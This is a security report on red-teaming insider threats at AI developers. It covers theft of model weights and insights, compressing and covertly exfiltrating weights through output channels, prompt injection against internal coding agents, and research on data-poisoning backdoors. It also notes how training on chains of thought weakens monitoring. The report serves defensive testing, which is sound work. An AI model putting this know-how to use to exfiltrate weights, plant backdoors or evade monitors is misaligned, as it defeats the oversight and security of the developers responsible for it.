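A request for a second login code stopped CISA's team at one of its target systems, but it would not have stopped an employee entitled to use that system. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) uses "insider threats" to mean employees or contractors with privileged access who might misuse, steal or maliciously alter a developer's internal models, perhaps with help from a foreign government or a criminal group. The designs below cover only theft and misuse, because alteration calls for different tests.

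### Why AI developers are exposed

Researchers at an AI developer need to read each other's code and experiment on the company's models, and asking permission every time would slow their work. Many come from universities, where people earn credit by sharing results. They also change jobs often and may join a direct competitor. Contractors also have privileged access, as do the outside evaluators who check models for dangerous abilities.

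Staff can also use models that the public can't. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally for about six weeks before announcing it in April 2026. Some insiders use "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safety filters. Delaney and colleagues want developers to tell regulators roughly how many people hold each kind of access. A control team could use the same figures to decide which roles to test.

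Despite their disagreements, RAND's experts gave bribery high scores, which suggests that few of them doubted the risk from insiders. Gekker and colleagues note that RAND prioritized reducing the number of people with access to sensitive systems.

In a February 2026 risk report that Delaney and colleagues quote, Anthropic said that sophisticated insiders were out of scope for ASL-3, one of its security standards. The company would therefore learn little beyond what it had already admitted from a test in which such an insider succeeded. It could start with an ordinary employee acting alone, then give her an outside team's tools and advice once her own attempts fail. Delaney and colleagues recommend both kinds of test, including some in which a state helps the insider.

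### Five test designs

| Test | What it measures | Who must know |
|---|---|---|
| A volunteer employee tries to take a marker file | What her normal access allows, and whether anyone notices | The volunteer and the control team |
| A tester applies for a job, or starts with a new employee's account | Identity checks; how far a newcomer can get | The control team and the head of personnel |
| A tester offers money or poses as a recruiter | Whether staff report the approach, and what the company then does | The control team; staff who agreed in advance to an approach at some point |
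| A volunteer copies files and then "resigns" | Whether the company notices, and how far back it looks | The volunteer, the control team and one person in personnel |
| The red team uses an outside evaluator's account | What the account opens, and whether it closes on time | The control team and one senior person at the evaluator |

An employee who volunteers to play the insider is more realistic than an outsider with a borrowed account. The outsider has to search for the model weights, which may set off alarms. An engineer who has worked at the company for three years knows where they are, and probably also which colleague approves requests without reading them. But she knows she won't go to prison, so she may take more risks than a real thief would.

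An employee who plays a malicious insider could use the test as an excuse for a real theft. The control team should give her narrow written instructions and a fixed end date, and someone outside her department should compare her activity with the instructions every day. If an analyst challenges her, she can keep up the pretence for a while, but to protect her, the control team should step in before anyone suspends her, calls the police or starts questioning her friends.

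### Applicants under false names

North Korean operatives have obtained IT jobs in the United States with stolen identities and AI-generated images, according to Gekker and colleagues. Some have used "laptop farms", where an accomplice keeps the employers' laptops running so that the operatives can control them from abroad. These cases concern IT jobs in general, so they don't show how often AI developers receive such applications.

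To test its recruiters, a developer can have a tester apply under an invented name. The test shows whether anyone notices inconsistencies in the applicant's history, or calls the referees on phone numbers the recruiters found themselves. Forging a passport would be a crime, so the control team may have to treat the document check as passed, which leaves that check untested. The tester should apply for an extra vacancy, so that no real candidate loses a job to the tester, and withdraw once the company makes an offer.

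The developer can test the next stage separately by sending a new employee's laptop to one tester and having a second tester operate it from another city. If nobody notices for a month, the developer would probably have missed a real laptop farm too. The developer learns little from such a short test about whether it would catch an agent who works honestly for three years before stealing anything.

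### Offers of money

Counting how many employees accept a test bribe is a poor way to measure the risk of bribery. Suppose 300 people can access the model weights and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of accepting a bribe. The chance that at least one would accept is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent, but there is an 82 per cent chance that nobody in a test of 20 of them would accept. If someone did accept, the company would have to decide what to do about a person who gave in to a temptation it had created.

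Measuring how staff report suspicious approaches is more useful. The head of security in the hypothetical engagement could ask everyone with access to the weights whether testers may approach them in the next year. A tester then offers some of those who agree a generous fee for a chat about "industry trends" and ends the contact at the first reply. The control team records how long the first report takes and whether the security team warns other staff. The results will probably overstate how well staff report real approaches, because people who agree to the test are likely to be more alert than their colleagues.

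Delaney and colleagues ask whether developers have confidential channels for employees who believe someone is targeting them. Testers can use a simulated offer to check whether such a channel works, but not whether an employee with a secret gambling debt would trust it. They should never simulate blackmail or threats to find out.

### Leavers who copy files

The best-documented theft by an AI developer's employee is Linwei Ding's. Google hired him as a software engineer in 2019. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors alleged that he uploaded confidential files about Google's AI chips and supercomputers to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before leaving the company, he downloaded the material to his own computer.

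Prosecutors told the jury that he took more than 500 files, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, while an earlier indictment alleged more than 1,000. At an even pace, that is one to three files a day, which an alarm set for large transfers would almost certainly miss. The uploads ended about seven months before he left, so a company that reviewed only a departing employee's last 30 days would have seen none of them.

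In a test modelled on this case, a volunteer would send a few specially marked decoy documents a day to an outside account for several months, then stop. Some months later, personnel would record her resignation. The control team would watch whether the resignation prompts a review and whether the review goes back far enough to cover the transfers. A second volunteer could copy everything in one evening to check that the alarms detect this easier case.

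Prosecutors also said that Ding had an intern use his badge several times to make it look as if he was at the office while he was promoting his own start-up in China. Testers can check whether anyone compares door records with login locations by having a volunteer work from another city while a colleague uses her badge at the office.

In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August, the judge threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Gekker and colleagues write that he stole the secrets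 to benefit China, which matches the jury's verdict but goes further than the remaining convictions.

His lawyers argued that he never used, transferred or sold the files, as Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports. They also said that many of the files were open to a wide range of Google's employees and contractors, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The jury still found him guilty of theft. But a security team has reason to check the claim about access, because if it was right, many other people could have taken the same files.

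Other cases are less settled. In 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued a former engineer for allegedly taking trade secrets. In September 2025, xAI brought a separate case against OpenAI (Chen, 2026, *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*), claiming that former employees had taken confidential information, including source code for its Grok chatbot, when they left for OpenAI. A judge permanently dismissed the case against OpenAI on 15 June 2026. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*, she said xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced one of the engineers, Xuechen Li, to take secrets, or that he disclosed any in a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. The ruling was about OpenAI's conduct, so it left open whether any former employee had copied files.

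Peter Kim, a former Broadcom engineer, admitted stealing trade secrets before he left the company. He consulted them while working for a start-up based in China, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*.

A leaver test can measure only the copying of files. People also take what they remember, and companies have limited power to stop them. Asan (2026) reports in *ABD'de, xAI'ın "ticari sırlarını çaldığı" iddiasıyla OpenAI'a açtığı dava düşürüldü* that the judge in xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI objected that xAI had treated asking a recruit about past work as equivalent to obtaining trade secrets.

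### Outside evaluators' accounts

Some tests of a model require extensive access to it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. At the lowest, the evaluator can only send the model questions and read its answers. At the middle level, she might also see some of the model's internal workings or retrain it on her own data. At the highest, she can inspect everything, including the weights. The framework draws on 39 experts and had Google's support.

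Two of the risks it describes apply at every level. A thief may steal the evaluator's password or access key, and access may stay open after the work ends. Hurel and colleagues illustrate the first with a 2025 theft of access tokens from Drift, a chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce accounts. The thieves used the tokens to steal large amounts of the companies' data. No evaluator was involved, but a developer that trusts an evaluator's credentials faces the same risk.

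Trusted outsiders can also cause a leak without a break-in at the developer. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

In one test, the evaluator agrees to let the red team use one of its accounts as a thief would. The red team signs in from an unfamiliar place, at hours when the evaluator never works, and tries to reach models the contract doesn't cover. It doesn't test the evaluator's own network unless the evaluator agrees to that too. An even cheaper test is to try every password, key and shared folder the evaluator had, the day after its contract ends. Hurel and colleagues recommend credentials that expire automatically and regular searches for dormant accounts, and this test shows whether either measure works.

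The red team must not read the evaluator's findings. An evaluator may be preparing a critical report on the developer that is paying for the test, and testers who opened the draft would give the developer early access to it. The control team can prevent this by having the evaluator set up a new account with the usual permissions and no real work in it.

### Fairness to the people tested

Aiming tests at Chinese staff because Ding was a Chinese national would be unfair, illegal in many countries and not very effective. Suppose 200 of a developer's 1,000 employees come from one country, and 5 in 1,000 of them are spies, compared with 1 in 1,000 of everyone else. These figures are invented and favour profiling, but they still imply an average of one spy among the 200 and 0.8 among the other 800. Testing only the 200 would miss 44 per cent of the spies and put about 199 honest people under suspicion.

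It would also overlook thefts that help domestic competitors. Anthony Levandowski became an executive at Uber, an American company, and pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret from Google's self-driving car programme (US Department of Justice, *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*).

Some governments put pressure on people whose relatives live within their reach, and a company that ignored this would fail the employees affected. It can offer confidential help to everyone with sensitive access and choose whom to test based on what they can access.

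Gekker and colleagues want AI developers to adopt parts of the government's security vetting and repeat the checks periodically, though they accept that not every part suits private work. The full government process covers finances, foreign contacts and travel, substance use, mental health treatment and social media. Questions about mental health treatment seem unsuitable because they could discourage people from seeking help.

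Monitoring can also harm innocent staff. Suppose an alarm for unusual copying catches a volunteer playing a malicious insider, but also flags 1 per cent of 2,000 honest colleagues each month. Investigators would then look into 20 innocent people a month. The test report should include these false alarms as well as the successful detection, because leaving them out would make the alarm look better than it is. Where possible, a company should first test barriers that don't require watching anyone, such as a rule that two people must approve any copy of the weights.

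**Whistleblowing.** A whistleblower can leave the same traces in a company's logs as a thief. An engineer who thinks her employer has hidden a dangerous test result may open documents outside her project, save copies and write to someone she doesn't know. If she has heard that security testers pose as journalists, she may not trust a real journalist.

Tests should never imitate or expose confidential reports of wrongdoing, even if a real attacker would. Testers should not pose as journalists, regulators or colleagues with a complaint, or file a false complaint to see who responds. The company should separate the channel for reporting suspicious offers from the one for reporting wrongdoing, so that it can test the first without touching the second. If testers reach confidential reports by accident, they should close them at once and tell only the person who runs the wrongdoing channel, not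 the control team, because a report might be about the head of security.

Excluding the reporting system from the test leaves out a route that a real attacker could use. The company can test that route by having an outside firm attack a copy of the system that contains no real reports.

Insider tests will sometimes uncover real misconduct by people who aren't involved in the test. The rules of engagement should specify what testers must report and to whom. A narrow rule seems best. Testers would report a theft in progress or a danger to someone's safety to a named lawyer, but would not disclose minor misconduct, such as an engineer watching football on her work laptop.

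## Testing weights, training clusters and internal AI agents

A volunteer who plays a malicious insider may know only one or two of the places where her company keeps its model weights. The control team needs to know all of them, because a thief will look for the least protected copy.

### Where the weights go

A training run saves a copy of the model's weights, called a checkpoint, every few hours so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. Engineers move the best checkpoints into storage, researchers experiment on them, staff use the finished model internally, and servers load it to answer the public. RAND also considers the case where another organisation runs the model on its own machines.

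| Stage | What the red team tries to reach | Control it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | A late checkpoint, from an account that should only run small jobs | Barriers between users of the cluster |
| Storage | The decryption key, or approval for an extra copy | Key management, and the rule that several people must approve a copy |
| Research | A complete copy, through tools meant for experiments | Restricted tools and output quotas |
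| Internal use | A session on an unreleased model without safety filters | Lists of who may use which model |
| Public service | The weights in a server's memory, and a way to send them out | Isolation of the servers and limits on outgoing data |
| Another organisation's machines | The copy held there | Encryption, and the terms of the contract |

Late in a training run, a checkpoint is worth almost as much as the finished model, and engineers easily forget the older ones. At SL2, RAND expects a company either to prevent untracked copies or to search for them regularly. Testers can draw up their own list of copies and compare it with the company's. A forgotten copy counts as a finding even if they never open it. They should also check laptops. Thiergart (2025) said in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, that AI companies' researchers sometimes still had weights on their laptops,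 which SL2 forbids.

Stored weights that are encrypted are useless without the key, so testers target the key or the people who can authorise a copy. At SL3, several people, including a senior executive, must approve every full copy. But experts told RAND that some operations or legal staff hold emergency accounts that bypass such rules. The control team can lend the testers one of these accounts to find out whether one person could export the model alone.

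Researchers need more from a model than its answers, and RAND accepts three ways to provide this access at SL3. Researchers can call a few functions that the security team has approved, run any code on a server that limits its total output, or work freely on an isolated network in a room where nobody may carry storage devices in or out. Each can fail in its own way. For example, if the security team approves a function that returns a single weight, a program can call it repeatedly until it has all of them. RAND notes that popular software for debugging and for studying a model's inner workings meets none of the three conditions, because it gives full access to the weights.

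Testers should also check how output limits add up across accounts. One of RAND's examples is a total limit of 1 per cent of the weights' size per year, or 20 gigabytes for a two-terabyte model. Another is a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each researcher, with at most 50 accounts. Together, those accounts could take out 600 gigabytes a year, 30 times the total limit in the first example. RAND thinks that even several researchers sharing their quotas would need too long for the theft to be worthwhile, but a company with only personal quotas would have a much looser limit than it might suppose. The control team can give the testers five accounts and see whether anyone adds up the accounts' output.

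**Internal use.** An attacker may only want to use a model. The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* calls on companies to keep an inventory of all their internal models, including those without safeguards and those that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave. Without an inventory, the control team may leave the most dangerous model out of the test.

Servers that handle public requests hold usable weights in memory and have to send data out all day. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an average user receives ten pages of text a day. That is about 30 kilobytes, so a million users would receive some 30 gigabytes a day, and an output limit below that would cut some of them off. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) offers a way to lower this limit. Text generally compresses much better than weights, so a company that compresses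 its answers can allow less data out.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) also recommends requiring every message that leaves a server to match an incoming request. A red team that controls one server can test this rule by trying to send a message that matches no request.

### Stealing a model without moving it

Nobody seems to have published a procedure for a safe test of weight theft, but a control team can assemble one from three parts.

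A marker file stored beside the weights shows whether a tester could have read them, but it is too small to trigger an alarm for large transfers or reach an output limit.

The second part is a dummy checkpoint, a file of the same size and format as the real one but filled with random numbers. The testers try to send it to a server that the control team owns. The dummy needs the same alarms as the real file, and the analysts must not know which file is the dummy. A thief can compress real weights, but random numbers hardly compress, so the testers should also send smaller dummies that represent compressed copies.

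The third part is that the testers stop before the last step, as in tests that could corrupt training data, so the real weights never reach a tester's machine. They work towards the weights until one more command would decrypt them, then record proof that they got that far and call the control team.

RAND's benchmarks include something similar to a dummy checkpoint, which is a fake copy of the weights kept on a poorly protected server. No employee has a reason to open the copy, so any access raises an alarm. RAND adds that many experts think such traps don't work. A company can test its own trap by not telling the red team about it.

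### How long a theft takes

Suppose the newest model of the head of security in the hypothetical engagement takes up two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. The time needed to send it is its size divided by the speed of the connection:

- At 100 megabits a second, it takes 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours.
- At 1 megabit a second, it takes 16 million seconds, or about 185 days.

A thief would probably send less than the whole file. RAND advises companies to assume that four bits per weight are enough for good performance, and to treat the effective size of the weights as at most a tenth of the file size.

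Brown and colleagues compressed much further, because a thief can repair the damage afterwards. They cut a small open model, Qwen2-1.5B, to 1.15 bits per weight, then trained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01 per cent of the amount used to train the original. Its accuracy on a standard knowledge test fell by only 1.6 per cent. They call this 16-fold compression, although 16 bits divided by 1.15 is nearer 14. They also suggest that 100-fold compression is possible, but the evidence for large models is weaker, because it comes mainly from measuring how closely the compressed weights matched the originals rather than how well a restored model performs.

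Brown and colleagues also estimate the chance that a thief finishes unnoticed. If the defenders have the same chance p of noticing the theft each day, a theft lasting T days succeeds with probability

(1 − p)ᵀ.

The last column of the table assumes that p is 2 per cent, an invented figure.

| What the thief sends | Time at 100 megabits a second | Time at 1 megabit a second | Chance of finishing unnoticed at 1 megabit |
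|---|---|---|---|
| The whole file, 2 terabytes | 44 hours | 185 days | 2% |
| Four bits per weight, 500 gigabytes | 11 hours | 46 days | 39% |
| 16-fold compression, 125 gigabytes | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 79% |
| 100-fold compression, 20 gigabytes | 27 minutes | 1.9 days | 96% |

At the slower speed, compression turns a theft that would almost certainly fail into one that would probably succeed.

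It is doubtful that the chance of detection is the same each day. Many alarms go off only above a threshold, and a transfer that stays below it on the first day will probably stay below it on the hundredth. The chance of stealing the whole file unnoticed could then be much higher than 2 per cent.

The time needed to steal weights also depends on the route. Brown and colleagues imagine a thief who controls a public server and hides the weights in ordinary-looking answers to his own accounts. Suppose he has 10,000 accounts and can use a tenth of their output for hidden data. If each account receives 30 kilobytes of text a day, he can extract 30 megabytes daily, and the 125-gigabyte copy takes more than 11 years. If each account instead receives half an hour of speech a day at 64 kilobits a second, the same copy takes about nine days. A red team with limited time should therefore test the voice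 service first.

### Testing the limit and the alarm together

The amount of data a thief steals is the transfer speed multiplied by the time until somebody stops the transfer. So a company that tests its output limit and its alarms separately can pass both tests and still have its model stolen.

Suppose one team confirms that data can't leave faster than 1 megabit a second, so stealing the whole file would take half a year. Another team confirms that analysts stop a slow transfer within 20 days. A thief could still take 216 gigabytes in 20 days, well over the 125 gigabytes needed for the compressed copy. The company would have to stop the thief within 11 days or lower the limit to below 0.6 megabits a second.

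Detection time depends on transfer speed, so the company can't assume that a time measured with a fast transfer also holds for a slow one. The testers should send the dummy at the highest speed the limit allows, then at a tenth of that speed, and record both when an alarm went off and when somebody stopped each transfer.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* explains why a hardware limit like the one Thiergart and colleagues propose works even if nobody notices the theft. If only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that, however they got in. This holds only for data sent over the network. A two-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, so testing the limit doesn't test whether guards would stop someone carrying one out.

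The intruder must also be unable to remove the limit on outgoing data. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, Anthropic enforces such controls in the network, while RAND's SL4 benchmark requires them in hardware. Someone who can change the network's settings may be able to remove a network-level limit, so the testers should try to do this with a network administrator's account. They should also ask for a list of exceptions, because engineers who need to move large files for legitimate work will have requested some, and a thief could use them.

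### Sparing the training run

Testers could do the most expensive damage in the training cluster. A large run spreads one calculation over thousands of chips, and a single failed machine can halt it. For example, if a cluster costs $50,000 an hour to run and saves a checkpoint every three hours, a crash at a random moment would destroy an average of 90 minutes of work, worth $75,000, and restarting would add to the cost. If the testers began a risky step just after a checkpoint and finished within 12 minutes, a crash during that step would destroy at most $10,000 of work.

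A small, unnoticed change to a training run could waste weeks of work, because engineers might keep building on it. Testers should therefore not be allowed to change anything in a live run. They can start on a small cluster with the same software, where they may break things. On the live cluster, they should only try to read files, while an engineer watches the run. They should run automated scans only on the small cluster, since even mild scans shut down parts of weapons that GAO studied.

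Before the test, the engineers record the state of the code and settings and save a checkpoint, which they keep until the run ends. At SL3, RAND expects companies to compare their security software frequently with a protected reference copy. The same kind of comparison can show whether the testers left anything behind.

If the company won't accept even a read-only test during a training run, it can test between runs, when the accounts and machines are in place but there is no work to lose. Fewer engineers may be watching then, so detection results could differ from those during a run.

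### Secrets that fit in a sentence

Output limits do almost nothing to protect algorithmic insights. A two-page description of a training method is about 6 kilobytes, which a 1-megabit-per-second connection can send in a twentieth of a second.

The same insight also tends to exist in several forms. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a training recipe that exists as code, as internal documentation and in its developers' memories. A thief can break into the code repository, take the documentation or get a developer to talk about it. Other copies may be in chat logs, abandoned program versions or a draft conference talk.

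A narrow test misses more when the target is an insight rather than model weights. A purely technical test leaves out about two-thirds of the 44 listed attack vectors, and some vectors that hardly matter for weights become serious for insights. For example, a photograph taken through an office window might capture a formula on a whiteboard, but not two terabytes of weights.

The study's 20 experts worried most about human intelligence attacks. Three of them specialised in such attacks but only one in AI research, so they were probably better placed to judge what attackers can do than what researchers would accidentally reveal.

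They also disagreed about physical protection. Some with cybersecurity backgrounds doubted that measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the cost, while most with intelligence backgrounds thought them essential for defending against states. A developer can partly settle the question for its own office by having a tester try to read a whiteboard from across the street.

To test the protection of insights without exposing real ones, the control team can invent one. In the hypothetical company, it might be a training setting with a made-up name, recorded with a slightly different value in each place:

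| Where the invented setting is | Value |
|---|---|
| Code | 0.31 |
| Design document | 0.34 |
| Chat channel | 0.37 |
| Memories of two volunteers who have agreed to an approach | 0.39 |

If the testers report the value 0.37, the chat channel leaked. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list a similar trick, the canary trap, among their level 4 measures for detecting leaks. The setting must have no effect on training, and the control team has to remove it after the test so that no engineer wastes a week of computing on it.

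The testers should be free to choose their route. If the rules forbid conversations, the test covers only the first three places and leaves out the one that worried the experts most.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose compartmentalisation as the main defence, dividing insights among projects so that few people know more than one. At level 4, they call for separate red-team exercises on each compartment. The control team can put an invented setting in each project, give a tester an account in one project and see which of the other projects' settings she can find. She should try the company's shared tools first, including its AI assistants.

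### Deceiving an agent instead of a person

An internal agent is an AI system that uses credentials and tools to act inside the developer's network. It may read bug reports, search documents and change code on an engineer's behalf.

An intruder may not need to deceive an internal coding assistant to get restricted code from it. The assistant often has broader permissions than the person using it, so its answers can include code that person isn't allowed to open. A tester can check for this by signing in as an ordinary employee and asking about an invented setting that appears only in restricted code.

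An intruder can also use prompt injection, placing instructions in text that the agent will read, such as a web page or a code comment. The agent may then follow those instructions with the engineer's permissions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2025 demonstration in which researchers used prompt injection against GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant, to show that an attacker could extract source code and access keys from private repositories. The demonstration targeted a commercial product, so it doesn't show how often such attacks succeed against AI developers' own agents. But security staff at frontier companies see leaks through internal AI tools as a growing concern, according to the same study.

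The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked better permission frameworks for agents third in importance among all the priorities they considered. The paper discloses that one of its authors co-founded a company that builds tools for overseeing agents.

For a test, the control team can put a harmless instruction in a bug report, such as an order to copy the marker file to another folder. It then records three things:

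- whether the agent obeys
- what else its credentials would have let it reach
- how long the defenders take to notice and revoke them

The time matters more than it would with a human victim, because an agent can open hundreds of files in a few minutes and the analysts may be used to seeing it do so. The plan for imitating Lapsus$ included an alarm for one account opening hundreds of unrelated pages. That alarm might go off all day if it covered agents, but excluding them would let an intruder who controlled an agent read whatever he liked without setting it off.

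Agents are easier to test repeatedly than people. Few companies could run 59 full red-team attacks, but a company can send an agent 3,000 test messages without upsetting staff. If all of them fail, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the success rate is about 0.1 per cent, provided the attempts are independent. At that rate, an attacker who sent 1,000 messages would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

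If the testers sent the agent 3,000 versions of one attack, they learned little about how it would handle a different attack. The result also no longer applies once the company changes the agent's model, tools or permissions, so testers should repeat the tests after each change.

An agent's actions may appear in the logs under an engineer's name, so the control team should be ready to explain this before anyone accuses the engineer of stealing the marker file.

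### The skills a team needs

RAND wants SL3 testers to have a record of finding serious flaws and to know operating systems and the methods of advanced attackers. For the tests described here, the team also needs someone who has run large training jobs. That person can tell which of many thousands of files are the weights, how far a thief could compress them, and which commands might crash the run. Another member should have experience attacking AI agents.

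A red team testing whether research insights can be stolen needs someone who is good at drawing people out in conversation and an AI researcher who can judge what the team has collected. Because the researcher may see the company's real secrets as well as the one invented for the test, it is safer to borrow someone from another of the company's projects than to hire someone who also works for competitors.

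The head of security can test a team's skills with a short trial before the contract starts. She can give each candidate team access to a small cluster that holds a discarded model and ask it to find the most valuable file within two days. A team that returns with a list of outdated software but no weights is not suited to this work.

### Leaks and intrusions at AI developers

*Closing the AI Security Gap* describes four incidents at AI developers. The essay gives few technical details, so the last column is this report's judgement of which test would have covered each incident.

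| Date | What reportedly happened | Test that would have covered it |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained information about its technology | A search for an invented insight, with staff messages in scope |
| March 2026 | A badly configured content system at Anthropic revealed information about Claude Mythos Preview early | An external technical test that includes publishing systems |
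| March 2026 | Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool | Marker text in the code, and a search for it in everything the company releases |
| April 2026 | Unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview through access given to a contractor | A red team using a contractor's account |

A developer can test its exposure to a theft like the one from the chatbot supplier Drift in 2025 by giving its testers one supplier's access token and seeing what they can reach with it.

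The essay treats the three incidents at Anthropic as signs of poor security. That seems a little strong for the two in March, which were publishing mistakes and don't show how well the company would have withstood an attack. The essay also puts frontier companies at roughly SL3 overall. A year earlier, Thiergart estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with some still much lower. Both are outsiders' estimates, and neither source cites red-team results.

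The essay doesn't report that any weights left the company in the April incident. The intruders wanted to use the model and had found a way to do so, so even a perfect output limit would have made no difference. A company that tested only for weight theft would have missed this route.

The unauthorised users got in on the day Anthropic launched its limited release of the model to selected organisations. A test of contractors' accounts a month earlier might have found nothing, because some of the accounts may not yet have had access to the model. For such a launch, the developer should repeat the test on the day it grants the new access. Publishing systems also need retesting, because one changed setting can invalidate a clean result from the week before.

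## Testing for sabotage and for failures of safety procedures

An output limit also doesn't stop an attacker from changing the weights in place, or from changing the things that shape them. The head of security in the hypothetical engagement could pass every theft test and still release a model that someone had tampered with.

| What the attacker changes | Example | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
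| Training data | Extra documents that teach the model a hidden response | Whoever screens incoming data |
| Training objective | A scoring rule that rewards the wrong answers | Engineers who review the training code |
| Safeguards | A filter switched off, or a new line in the model's standing instructions | Whoever approves changes to the live product |
| Evaluation results | A failed safety test recorded as a pass | Anyone who compares the report with the raw logs |

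*AI Integrity* divides attacks on a model into sabotage, which makes it perform worse, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Sabotage is easier to spot because benchmark scores fall. Subversion includes consistent political bias, which evaluators can find by asking enough political questions. It also includes backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger. Delaney and colleagues also count safety research and the company's own evaluations as targets. They warn that the damage could compound because models now help produce the data that trains their successors.

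### How small a change can be

Earlier studies of data poisoning assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, which for a frontier model would be an enormous amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish.

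Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when their training text included 250 poisoned documents, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text.

The backdoors made models produce gibberish, which is much less serious than espionage, and Anthropic itself called them "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out, the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a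 complex way of stealing data. *AI Integrity* therefore seems to overstate the result when it says the study suggests that a few samples can poison models of any size.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour and included the later training. They poisoned the initial training text of three small models, then used clean data to train the models as agents that type commands on a user's computer. When an agent met the trigger, it was supposed to produce a command that would let the attacker run any program on that computer.

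About 500,000 poisoned documents made up 0.1 per cent of the training text. With that many, the largest model (4 billion parameters) produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 per cent of prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, and for 10.5 per cent when it was a rare string of characters. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the figure was 1.4 per cent, from a single training run. This attack therefore needed far more poisoned documents than the gibberish attack did, but it worked better on larger models. Nobody has published such a test at frontier scale.

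The evidence on fine-tuning, the later and smaller stage of training, is mixed. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to teach a 4-billion-parameter model to use a tool covertly. None succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49 per cent of the data, but attempts commonly succeeded from about 1,000. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), about 90 poisoned examples made a model obey harmful requests after a trigger, but a further stage of clean training switched the backdoor off.

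The same type of clean training left the backdoor intact in the experiment by Hu and colleagues, possibly because the training dealt with harmful requests. It therefore directly opposed the first backdoor but had little to do with typing commands. A developer can't rely on later training to remove a behaviour that the training doesn't address.

Ordinary evaluations may not help either. On standard benchmarks, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent and the clean one 58.3 per cent.

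### Tampering at ByteDance and xAI

In October 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. It said that its commercial models were unaffected and rejected online claims that he had disrupted more than 8,000 chips and cost the company tens of millions of dollars. Outsiders can't check either version. But the intern evidently had enough access to damage his colleagues' work, and a developer can test whether its own interns do too by giving a volunteer an intern's account on a small copy of the training cluster. The control team would record whether she can affect other people's training jobs, and how long her colleagues spend looking for an ordinary bug before anyone suspects tampering.

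xAI's cases involved a live product. In February 2025, users found that the standing instructions of its chatbot Grok told it to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. One of xAI's founders blamed an employee who had made the change without approval. In May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the instructions and had got round its review process. It promised to publish the instructions, to prevent employees from changing them without review and to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

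Both changes were crude enough for the public to notice. An instruction that affected one answer in 10,000 could have stayed in place for months. To test its defenses against such changes, a developer can ask a volunteer to add a harmless sentence to a product's instructions without approval, on a copy that serves only staff. The developer can then see whether the system accepts the sentence and who notices it.

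Training can also go wrong without an attacker. Delaney and colleagues report at least two incidents in which Anthropic accidentally trained models, including Claude Mythos Preview, against their chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. Such training can teach a model to write reasoning that looks acceptable, which makes the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Anthropic said it was unsure how much the mistake had affected Mythos Preview's overall reasoning. A saboteur could probably make the same change deliberately and claim it was a mistake.

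### Breaking in, then misusing the access

According to *AI Integrity*, a successful attacker usually gets into the developer's infrastructure first, through an intrusion, stolen credentials or an insider, and then misuses the development process to sabotage or subvert a model.

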